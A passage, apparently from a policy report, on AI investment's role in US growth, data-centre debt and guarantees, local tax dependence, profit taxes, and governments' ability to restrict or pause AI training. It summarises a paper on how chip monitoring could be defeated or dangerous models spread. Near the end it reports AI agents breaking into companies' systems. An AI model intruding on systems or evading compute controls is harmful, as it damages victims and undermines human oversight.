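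Breeden asked whether important firms should have completely separate back-up systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems from bare machines. One bank could also take over another's basic services during a disruption, as Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme has arranged since 2022. This would help only if the second bank had different suppliers.

### Who could still step in

Stock exchanges already stop trading automatically when prices fall sharply. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent, unless it is late in the afternoon. If the fall reaches 20 percent, trading stops for the rest of the day. Separate rules pause trading in individual stocks. The pauses give people time to check whether a fall has a real cause and give buyers time to raise money.

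Automatic trading pauses can work at machine speed. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index was down about 9 percent at its worst point and recovered much of this within half an hour. A five-second pause in trading of one futures contract, triggered by a rule people had written beforehand, helped stop the fall. Officials could not have made that decision in time.

China's experience in January 2016 showed the limits of circuit breakers. A new rule halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. On 7 January the market shut within half an hour of opening, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before the next halt. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. A pause also won't stop a sell-off if every fund's model still recommends selling when trading resumes. Most bonds and currencies trade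 outside the exchanges that circuit breakers cover, and cryptocurrencies trade all night.

Breeden said researchers could explore "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Whether regulators could use such a switch would depend on who was left to trade. About nine-tenths of American share trading continued during ChatGPT's outages in 2023. If AI agents instead placed most of the orders to buy, switching them off would remove buyers as well as sellers. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that trading agents could threaten the supply of ready buyers and sellers even if nobody switched them off (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Regulators could also close the market, which a society can bear for a while, as it did when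 the New York Stock Exchange missed four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Bank deposits are more urgent because people need them to buy food. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank, most of them companies, withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed it the next morning. Suppose a bank has enough cash to pay out 15 percent of its deposits. If customers withdraw 1 percent a day, officials have 15 days to find a buyer or arrange a loan. If customers' AI agents withdraw 5 percent an hour, officials have three hours. Some financial institutions already restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts, according to Business Quarter. A limit on how fast agents could move money would give officials more time, but it would make it harder for customers to leave a bank that paid low interest.

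A transaction is easiest to reverse when it passes through a known institution. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices far from those just before the crash. Card companies can reverse a charge. The issuer of USDC can freeze tokens at an address, but by the time somebody reports a mistake, an agent may have sent them elsewhere. Courts can order a person to repay money even when nobody can undo the original payment, but they need to know who that person is. That may be impossible if the seller is in an unknown country and identified only by a wallet address.

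Supervisors can demand records from the firms they regulate, but those firms may not be able to explain them. Only 24 percent of the firms in the British survey said they had a deep understanding of their third-party AI systems, and 81 percent relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety, according to 凤凰网. A bank can investigate a bad decision by giving the model the same information again and varying it piece by piece, but only if the bank saved that information and the supplier still offers the same version of the model. A bank that rents a model can't guarantee that the version will remain available, because the supplier may withdraw it at any time.

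Most international guidance so far is about individual firms. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) describes 12 sound practices that the FSB proposed in June 2026, which cover boards' responsibilities and the management of AI from development to use. A bank could follow all of them without knowing that nine competitors had bought the same model. A supervisor could find this out by asking every bank which model and version it uses for each important decision and comparing the answers in a spreadsheet.

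Supervisors would need more than that to follow what thousands of agents do in a market. Breeden proposes that central banks use AI themselves, perhaps with a "digital twin" of the financial system that simulates how its participants affect each other. She also thinks it is unrealistic for a person to approve everything agents do. She is probably right about both, but supervisors who need AI to understand a market would be unable to follow it if an outage hit their systems and the traders' at the same time. For that case they would need a simpler fallback, such as the power to close markets and limit withdrawals without first knowing what went wrong.

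## Growth, debt and public budgets that rest on AI investment

An economy can depend on building AI before it depends on using it. While a data centre is being built, its owner pays electricians, power companies and chip makers, and this spending counts as investment even if the data centre has no users yet. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a 200-megawatt campus, which draws about as much electricity as 170,000 American homes, at $8.2 billion. Of this, about $2.2 billion is for the building, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure, and $5.6 billion for computers and networks.

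Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. The five largest cloud companies spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects more than $800 billion in 2026. The extra $400 billion equals about 1.3 percent of American gross domestic product (GDP), before subtracting imports and spending abroad. To add as much again in 2027, the companies would have to spend $1.2 trillion. If they spent $800 billion again, their investment would add nothing to growth.

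### Would stopping AI halt the economy?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, wrote in May that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". His evidence was that AI had supplied 75 percent of GDP growth in the first quarter. *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) describes official data that are close to this figure. The economy grew at an annual rate of 2 percent, and investment in information-processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of that. But these categories also include drug research and payroll software, and the figure doesn't account for the imports needed to supply the equipment.

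An industry can supply most of a year's growth and still be a small part of the economy. *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning American think tank, puts the AI-related categories at 7.7 percent of GDP. If they had stopped growing in the first quarter, the economy would have grown by about 0.5 percent instead of 2. Asianet Newsable confused the two measures when it reported an earlier warning from Sacks. It wrote that AI-related investments had accounted for nearly half of American GDP, when they had accounted for nearly half of GDP growth.

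An industry's share of growth also becomes meaningless when growth is low. U.S. growth in the last quarter of 2025 was first estimated at 1.4 percent and later revised to 0.2 percent (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). An industry that contributed 0.7 percentage points would have supplied half of growth on the first estimate and 350 percent on the second, even though its contribution was the same. Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that the United States would "basically be in a recession right now without data centers". One could say something similar about almost any growing industry in a quarter with 0.2 percent growth.

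A fairer calculation subtracts imports and adds the spending of people who feel richer because AI has raised share prices:

$$\text{contribution} = \text{rise in AI investment} - \text{rise in AI imports} + 0.02 \times \text{rise in share values due to AI}$$

Each term is a percentage of GDP. The 0.02 comes from EPI's standard estimate that people spend about two cents more for each dollar their shares gain. American households own roughly $40 trillion of shares, so a 10 percent rise in share prices leads them to spend about $80 billion more, or 0.3 percent of GDP.

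The latest official figures do little to support Sacks. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. The table compares this with the other estimates.

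| Percentage points of growth | Investment | Imports | Share prices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks's claim, first quarter of 2026 | 1.52 | Left out | Left out | 1.5 |
| EPI, based on the first half of 2025 | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| Econbrowser, third quarter of 2026 | Cancels out | Cancels out | 0.3 | 0.3 |

EPI counts only investment above its usual contribution before the pandemic, and assumes that a third or more of the equipment came from abroad. Its share-price figure is the spending that would disappear if shares returned to a more normal price relative to company profits. EPI's later summary, *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, raises the total to over one point. The 0.3 in the last row is only an illustration that assumes AI raised share prices by 10 percent over a year. Econbrowser's calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations,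 which uses mostly local labour, so the true total for the third quarter was probably higher.

Most of the growth in that quarter came from consumer spending, which grew at a rate of 4.2 percent, according to *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026). Consumer spending makes up about 68 percent of GDP, so it contributed roughly 2.9 of the 4.3 points. AI investment also displaces other activity. Home building shrank as data centres squeezed it out, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). It would probably recover somewhat if fewer data centres competed for builders and loans.

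The next table estimates what a reversal would do. It starts from $800 billion of AI investment a year in a $31 trillion economy and assumes, for illustration, that half of the spending goes on imports and that share prices fall by 10, 25 or 40 percent.

| $ billion in the first year | Investment stays level | Investment halves | Investment stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost investment | 0 | 400 | 800 |
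| Imports no longer needed | 0 | −200 | −400 |
| Lost consumer spending | 80 | 200 | 320 |
| Total loss | 80 | 400 | 720 |
| Percent of GDP | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

If all AI investment stopped within a year, an economy that would otherwise have grown by 2 percent would shrink slightly. Job losses among builders and suppliers would make this worse, while lower interest rates could offset part of it. Sacks would be right that growth had halted, but the country would still produce about $30 trillion of goods and services a year. His claim was also about stopping progress in AI. If only progress stopped, cloud companies would still have reasons to build data centres for existing models, though investors who had paid for progress might still cut their spending by more than the pause required.

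Past booms suggest losses of a similar size. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin, found that growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after earlier investment booms ended. The largest fall followed the American technology boom of the 1990s, although that boom was small relative to GDP.

Aldasoro and colleagues did not consider the AI boom especially large. Spending on data centres and chip factories had reached about 1 percent of GDP by mid-2025, while the booms in Japanese commercial property in the 1980s and Australian mining in the 2000s were more than five times as large. Van Nieuwerburgh expects AI investment to average 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than the 2.4 percent that American railways absorbed between 1865 and 1890. The two estimates differ mainly because his includes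 data centres that companies have only planned. Shortages of power or chips could stop companies from building many of them. If his forecast is right, though, a later fall in investment would do more damage than one today.

### Who pays for a data centre

Cloud companies used to pay for most of their data centres from the cash their businesses generated. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five largest to spend more than they generate for the first time in 2026. Moltzen (2026) reports in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* that Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion in the quarter to September, while the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment.

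Outside investors supply much of the rest. They often put their money into a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own one project and borrow against its income.

| Participant | Role | Loss if demand for AI falls |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Rents computing power from a cloud company | Income from its customers |
| Cloud company | Leases the data centre for years | Rent for computers that nobody uses |
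| Data-centre developer | Builds it and pays a small part of the cost | Its stake in the project |
| Special-purpose vehicle | Owns it and collects the rent | Passes losses on to its owners and lenders |
| Private credit fund | Lends to the vehicle directly | Interest and part of the loan |
| Insurer or pension fund | Buys the vehicle's bonds or invests in the credit fund | Money set aside for policyholders or pensioners |

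OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, so lenders would be reluctant to finance a huge building for them alone. Lenders will finance it if a cloud company such as Microsoft has promised to pay the rent.

Meta's Hyperion data centre, which should open in 2029, shows how such a deal works. Meta sold 80 percent of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, then borrowed $27 billion, which covered about 90 percent of the cost. Meta is the only tenant and has agreed to five leases of four years each, but it can leave whenever one ends. If it leaves, the owners put the building up for sale, and Meta pays any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum price. To use invented figures, if the minimum were $20 billion and the building sold for $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion.

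Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that Beignet's interest rate of 6.58 percent was at least one percentage point higher than Meta would have paid to borrow directly. The difference adds more than $5 billion in interest over the life of the debt. In return, neither the future leases nor the guarantee appears as debt in Meta's accounts for now, which helps support its share price. The lenders are well protected as long as Meta can pay.

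Other projects have weaker guarantees. Suppose a $10 billion data centre is funded with $1 billion from its owners, $2 billion of risky loans and $7 billion of safer loans that the project must repay first. If its value falls by 25 percent, the owners lose their $1 billion and the lenders behind the risky loans lose three quarters of their money. If it falls by 45 percent, the lenders behind the safer loans lose $1.5 billion too. Such falls are plausible before the loans are repaid, because chips lose value quickly and the loans often run for many years.

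Private lenders do not seem to have charged more for this risk. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds had lent over $200 billion to AI-related companies at interest margins of 6.2 percentage points, against 6.1 for other borrowers. Share prices, by contrast, implied exceptional profits. They concluded that lenders might be underestimating the risk, or shareholders might be expecting too much. Only about 5 percent of the average private credit fund's loans were to AI-related companies.

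### The $3 trillion of commitments

The Federal Reserve first examined these arrangements closely in its Financial Stability Report of November 2026. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that seven large technology companies had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started and made more than $2 trillion of other commitments. The other commitments include guarantees like Meta's and contracts that require a company to pay for goods or services even if it doesn't use them.

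The $3 trillion is a maximum, not an estimate of likely losses. It adds up payments due over many years without discounting the later ones to present value, and the report warns against comparing it directly with debt. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the companies' filings and found that most of it was their own leases and orders. Guarantees for other companies made up about 4 percent. Some of the spending will also bring in revenue, since companies can use the data centres they rent.

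Ordinary debt is also growing quickly. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in the first ten months of 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This debt rose from under 6 percent to about 31 percent of borrowing by highly rated non-financial companies. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private lenders and electricity companies. The Federal Reserve found that life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the debt.

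Federal Reserve governor Barr said in a speech on 16 November that the complexity matters because investors who can't tell who would bear the losses may sell everything connected with AI when the mood changes, including sound investments. Some companies also have several roles in the same deal. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) describes how a chip maker may invest in an AI company, sell it chips and guarantee the chips' future value. If that AI company fails, the chip maker loses its investment and a customer, and may have to pay on the guarantee.

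There are also reasons to expect less damage than in 2008. The same Federal Reserve report found that banks' capital was near historic highs and that household debt had fallen relative to GDP. EPI points out that the technology crash of 2000 and 2001 did not spread through the banking system, because shareholders had financed most of the investment and bore the losses. In 2008, lenders had financed houses with debt, so defaults spread losses from one lender to the next. The more AI companies borrow, the more a crash would resemble 2008, though nothing yet suggests losses on that scale.

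### The dispute over public rescues

A company is "too big to fail" if its collapse would do so much harm that the government would probably rescue it. If lenders expect a rescue, the company can become more likely to need one. Suppose lenders believe a company has a 4 percent chance of defaulting each year, and that they would lose half their money if it did. They need about 2 percentage points of extra interest to cover the expected loss. If they think the government would repay them in half of all defaults, they need only one point. On $100 billion of debt, this subsidy, which Congress has never voted for, saves the company $1 billion a year and gives it a reason to borrow more.

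In November 2025, while still in office, Sacks warned that a reversal of AI investment could cause a recession and added that "we can't afford to go backwards". Some readers took this as support for a bailout, but he replied that he had already opposed one and didn't believe anybody needed it. The two positions are compatible, since a government can encourage investment and still let individual companies fail. But lenders who hear his warning may reasonably doubt that the government would not intervene if AI investment reversed.

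Feeley's *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs* (2026) predicts that the US government will end up carrying the risk of data-centre debt. The title refers to the mortgage company that the government took over in 2008. Feeley extends an argument by Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, that AI developers face such large liabilities that they will have to ask the government to nationalise them. This is an opinion about what politicians would do, and no government has yet had to decide whether to step in.

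EPI recommends helping households instead of AI companies. Under its plan, the Federal Reserve would respond to a recession by cutting interest rates, and Congress would increase unemployment benefits, food aid and payments to parents. EPI considers the 2008 rescue too generous to large banks, but approves of the Federal Reserve's emergency lending, which kept credit available without saving particular firms. The plan has a weakness in late 2026, because prices are already rising faster than pay and lower interest rates could push prices up further. A collapse in investment would reduce that pressure, but perhaps not immediately.

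The case for rescuing an AI developer is weaker than the case for rescuing a bank. When a developer goes bankrupt, its models and the data centres it rents still exist, and a competitor can buy or lease them. Customers might need temporary funding to keep the service running while a court arranged the sale, but shareholders and lenders could take the losses. A bank failure, by contrast, can leave people unable to pay their rent within hours. If AI losses threatened banks or insurers, the government could protect depositors and policyholders without rescuing the developer.

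### A county that taxes computers

Local governments can depend on AI investment far more than the country as a whole does. Loudoun County, Virginia, has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, which supply roughly a third of the county's revenue. Much of this comes from a tax on the computers inside them. Computers lose taxable value every year, so the county needs data-centre owners to keep buying new ones.

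A hypothetical example with rounded figures shows how quickly the money could disappear. A county raises $3 billion a year, including $700 million from data centres' computers and $300 million from their buildings. It taxes each computer on 50 percent of its purchase price in the first year, then 40, 30, 20 and finally 10 percent. Owners have been replacing a fifth of their computers each year. Then they stop buying new ones but keep all their existing ones running.

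| | Computer tax, $ million | Lost revenue, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 700 | 0 |
| Year 1 | 513 | 187 |
| Year 2 | 373 | 327 |
| Year 3 | 280 | 420 |
| Year 4 | 233 | 467 |

By the third year the county has to find $420 million, or 14 percent of its budget, even though no data centre has closed and people can use AI as before. It could charge each of its 150,000 households another $2,800 a year, or cut 4,200 jobs that cost $100,000 each, many of them in schools. A $300 million reserve would cover the first year and about a third of the second. Unlike the federal government, a county generally can't keep borrowing to pay salaries.

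If this revenue fell, data centres would not provide many local jobs to make up for it. Bove cites Brookings researchers who found that the economic benefits of a typical large data centre decline substantially once construction ends. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax to attract the companies, so state governments may gain less than counties.

The hypothetical county could still refuse permission for new data centres. Operators would keep replacing the computers in its existing ones, so the county would lose only future growth in revenue. Closing all of them within a year would cost it a third of its budget. If the county closed them gradually over ten years, its revenue from them would fall by $100 million each year. Growth of 5 percent in its other $2 billion of revenue would initially cover that loss, but that money could then no longer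 pay for rising wages or a larger population, so residents would still have to accept higher taxes or fewer services.

### When a loss takes away a choice

A fall in AI investment could be very expensive without making the country less able to govern itself. American output fell by about 4 percent in the recession of 2007 to 2009, nearly twice the loss in the worst case above. In 2010, with unemployment still above 9 percent, Congress passed the most extensive banking reform since the 1930s. The crisis had made voters angry with the banks, which made strict rules easier to pass.

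The speed of a decline in AI investment also makes a large difference. If investment halved over five years instead of one, the estimated loss of 1.3 percent of GDP would reduce growth by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. A government could choose that gradual decline and use the time to find other work for builders. A sudden halt would be harder to choose, particularly if insurers had to sell bonds while prices were falling and several counties lost revenue in the same year.

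A government would lose the option to pause if a pause caused failures that it could neither absorb nor contain in time. The Federal Reserve's figures don't show that the United States has reached this point. But officials who can't tell which insurers hold the losses might reject a pause that the country could afford, because they would have to plan for the worst case. Van Nieuwerburgh recommends that companies disclose more about their lease terms and guarantees. Supervisors could then estimate each insurer's losses before a government had to decide.

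## Whether governments can still tax, restrict or pause AI

If officials reject a pause because they can't tell which insurers would fail, they are giving in to a pressure that nobody has to apply on purpose. Political scientists described this pressure decades ago, when the investors were owners of factories and mines. It matters for AI because taxes, restrictions and pauses all threaten investments, though by very different amounts.

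### How markets punish reform

In *The Market as Prison* (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that markets punish many reforms automatically. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) explains that a government can't order people to invest, hire staff or lower prices, so it has to give them a reason to. If a reform makes investment less attractive, owners invest less, which leads to unemployment or a sluggish economy. The owners don't have to threaten anyone or act together. For example, no party proposes doubling the minimum wage overnight, because its leaders can foresee the job losses.

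Lindblom wrote in 1977 of the "privileged position of business". Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies the phrase to Tesla's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where it opened a factory. The hypothetical county from the previous section is in a position similar to Brandenburg's. If it adopted strict noise limits and data-centre owners responded by putting their new computers elsewhere, its revenue would start to fall within a year, even if no owner had complained.

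Lindblom's argument is more useful for predicting the direction of the punishment than its size. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger found that New Jersey's 1992 minimum wage increase did not reduce the number of fast-food jobs, although other economists disputed this. Farrelly also notes that, in Lindblom's account, markets hold back change without completely stopping it. Officials therefore need to estimate the loss before calling a reform impossible. In the previous section, the estimated cost of halving AI investment within a year was about 1.3 percent of American GDP.

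### Taxing AI profits without losing the investment

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, used a formal model to test the claim that governments must protect the owners of productive wealth. They concluded that the claim is false once a suitable set of taxes and transfers is in place. By taxing the profits that owners consume and sparing those they invest, a government can divide consumption between wage earners and owners in almost any way while private investment continues. But they found that the same policies do reduce investment when people expect them but they have not yet taken effect.

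Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ABC News in June 2026 that long-term support for people hurt by AI might involve taxes on AI companies or higher capital gains or corporate taxes, according to 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*. He was listing possibilities and did not propose a rate or design. The design matters a lot, as a hypothetical 40 percent tax on AI profits shows.

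Suppose a company can spend €100 million on computers that bring in €115 million a year later and are then worthless. It could earn 10 percent on another investment, so it will buy the computers only if they earn at least that much. Under an ordinary profit tax, it deducts the cost when the income arrives, while under an investment-sparing tax, it deducts the whole cost when it pays for them.

| Invented figures, € million | No tax | Ordinary tax | Investment-sparing tax, in force | Investment-sparing tax, starting next year |
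|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the computers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tax saved today | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Company's own money | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Income next year | 115 | 115 | 115 | 115 |
| Tax next year | 0 | 6 | 46 | 46 |
| Income after tax | 115 | 109 | 69 | 69 |
| Return on its own money | 15% | 9% | 15% | −31% |
| Does it invest? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The investment-sparing tax leaves the return unchanged because it reduces the company's outlay *I* and its income *R* by the same proportion τ:

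$$\frac{(1-\tau)R}{(1-\tau)I} = \frac{R}{I}$$

In the last column, the company pays for the computers before it can deduct them but receives the income after the tax has begun, so it does better to wait a year. The investment is then only a year late if parliament passes the law on time, but it could be delayed for years if the debate continues. Even a rumour of the tax can be enough to make the company wait. If it thinks the tax has a probability *p*, it expects to keep 115 − 46*p* million euros, which is less than the €110 million it needs once *p* exceeds 11 percent.

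Parliament can avoid most of this by promising from the start that companies may deduct earlier investments, with interest. In the example, the company would deduct €110 million next year, pay €2 million in tax and earn 13 percent, so it would go ahead. Investors would have to believe the promise, which is easier in a country that rarely changes its tax laws retroactively.

This promise would not fix the tax's other weaknesses. The company makes €9 million from the project with the tax and €15 million in a country without it, so if it needs only one such data centre, it will build it abroad. Parliament could respond by taxing sales to domestic customers, wherever the computers are. A tax on AI developers alone might also raise little if most of the profit goes to the owners of chips and data centres.

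It would also raise very little during a boom. A company that spends more on data centres than its operations bring in, as Amazon recently did, would owe nothing until its investment slowed. A government that needed money immediately to replace lost wages would have to tax something else or accept less investment.

An investment-sparing tax in effect makes the government a partner that pays 40 percent of the cost of every data centre and receives 40 percent of its income. Parliament would face a weaker form of Lindblom's punishment for introducing the tax, but a stronger one for any later restriction on AI, because that restriction would also reduce the government's own revenue.

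### How governments could lose the ability to pause

Taxes leave AI companies free to build what they like. A government that wanted to stop them from training more powerful models would face technical obstacles as well as economic ones. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out 15 ways governments could lose the ability to stop such training. The institute is a Californian non-profit whose researchers have proposed an international agreement to restrict AI development.

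The paper first describes the system governments would need to restrain AI. They would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power. To enforce the ban, they would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and restrict research that would make training cheaper. Rival countries would inspect one another. Barnett then asks what could make each part fail and how hard the failure would be to reverse.

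| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Owners defeat the monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
| Training limits | | Developers train across many small sites, or researchers evade restrictions | Better algorithms or new methods need much less computing power |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one, releases one, or lets one spread by itself |
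| Politics | AI companies gain influence, states refuse inspections, or nobody enforces the rules | The public depends on AI or supports its development, or relations between countries change | |

Barnett groups public dependence on AI and public support for it in a single pathway, although they are different obstacles to restraint. People who hope for new medicines can support AI development without relying on any existing system. He expects the visible downsides of restraint to grow as companies, armies and households use AI more, and as investors fund data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. In his account, public dependence strengthens AI companies' political influence, which in turn worsens the effects of dependence.

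Dependence is still one of the less decisive pathways on his list. Better algorithms are a greater threat. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today and the chips themselves do not improve, then the time until 100 chips are enough is

$$t = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln g}$$

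where *g* is the yearly factor. This gives 6.3 years if *g* is 3 and 1.7 years if it is 60. A ban that covered only large data centres would stop working at that point, however willing the public was to support it. This is why Barnett thinks a pause of more than a few months would also require limits on research.

His ratings of what can be reversed are judgements, not based on measurements. He accepts that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, and concludes that governments should act early. A sceptic could use the same uncertainty to argue against acting early, because early restrictions also have drawbacks and may turn out to be unnecessary. But most of his recommendations, such as tracking chips, requiring developers to report what their models can do, and negotiating with China, would be much less disruptive than a pause.

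Some of these recommendations conflict with other ways of reducing dependence. Barnett wants governments to limit small buyers' purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing power from a few large data centres instead. That would make chips easier to count but leave more customers dependent on the large cloud companies. A country that builds its own data centres and runs open-weight models gains protection against a foreign cut-off. But inspectors have more sites to visit if many countries do this, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that proves dangerous.

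### What a halt would leave running

Barnett's system would ban the training of more powerful models but let people keep using existing ones, which would make a halt far cheaper for anyone who relies on AI. The hypothetical benefits office would keep deciding 50,000 claims a month with its current model. Its exit cost would be close to zero, compared with at least €89.2 million for giving up AI altogether. If parliament changed the rules on benefits, the office would need to adapt its model, but Barnett would permit small training runs and training for narrow, safe purposes.

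The office would miss out on later improvements, so the shortfall *D* in the exit-cost equation would be the difference between today's model and the better one that developers would have built. Forgoing an improvement is easier than losing a service, because the office hasn't yet dismissed anyone or rearranged its work around it.

A halt does much less to limit the losses from investment dependence. If it cut AI investment by half, which is roughly the share of OpenAI's computing power that went to research and training in 2025, the previous section's estimates imply that the United States would still suffer more than half of the first-year loss from a complete stop in AI investment.

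Existing models must also be safe enough to stay in use. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but a customer can run the finished model on a few. If someone had already trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips to make sure nobody was using it. A government that deleted every copy could still be unable to prove this to its rivals, because the parameters of the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

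Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build a directly harmful one. By June 2026, Anthropic had said, in 6abc's paraphrase, that AI was almost able to develop itself. If that is right, some existing models may be close to Barnett's limit, and a halt that left them running would have to include checks on how customers used them. The benefits office could probably keep working under such checks, because deciding claims doesn't look like AI research.

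A halt would be most disruptive if countries didn't trust each other's monitoring. Barnett describes switching off or disconnecting the chips, with inspectors from rival states watching, as a last resort. The benefits office would then lose its AI, and people might rely on AI more by then than when the halt began, because they would have kept using it in the meantime. A government that wanted to count on people being able to keep using AI during a halt would have to start the halt before anyone had trained a dangerous model, and would still need a fallback in case the monitoring failed.

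### Restrictions that governments adopted in 2026

Governments introduced several new restrictions on AI in 2026, which suggests that dependence had not already taken away their choices. In September, the two largest American school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026).

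These bans show that a large public body can still restrict how AI is used. They are also among the easiest restrictions to adopt, because teachers taught without generative AI until a few years ago and mostly still know how. The bans have lasted less than three months, too short a time to tell whether schools can enforce them. Districts also can't stop pupils from using chatbots at home.

Three US states have set rules for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and will require them to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois has gone further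 by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

None of these requirements would interrupt a service that anyone relies on. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws did not think they had solved the problem. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, they urged AI companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe. They cited AI agents that had hacked companies, and warned that essential systems were at risk.

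Congress could still override the state laws. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Washington has been debating this step, known as federal preemption. California's law has lasted eleven months, but its future is uncertain for reasons that have little to do with dependence.

In the November elections, candidates of both parties blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A local vote against a data centre limits where companies can build, but not what they do with their models, and they can usually look for a site elsewhere.

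| Restriction | What it limits | How long it has lasted by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| School bans, New York City and Los Angeles | Use | Less than three months since the announcements |
| California's SB 53 | Terms | Eleven months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Terms | Not yet in force |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Terms | Not yet in force, with audits from 2028 |
| Local votes against data centres | New building in one place | About a month for those held in November |

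No entry in the table directly limits AI development. Local refusals could slow it by making computing power scarcer, but only if companies ran out of willing places. June's export order on two Anthropic models came closest to a direct limit, but it concerned who could use finished models.

The record therefore shows that governments can still restrict AI in some ways. It is weak evidence about whether they could take more expensive measures, because no government tried them. A parliament might easily ban chatbots in primary schools but be unable to remove AI from its benefits offices.

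### The dispute over slowing down

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter says that society may need "the option to buy time", but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces the text and gives a count of 1,224 signatures. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

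The letter says that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated. Two companies might both prefer to spend six more months testing their models, but each has a reason to skip the extra testing, either to keep up with the other or to take the lead if the other waits.

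Companies sometimes slow down on their own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had paused model training after its agents broke into other companies' systems in July. He added that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare its defences. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Lotz. Amodei called that delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

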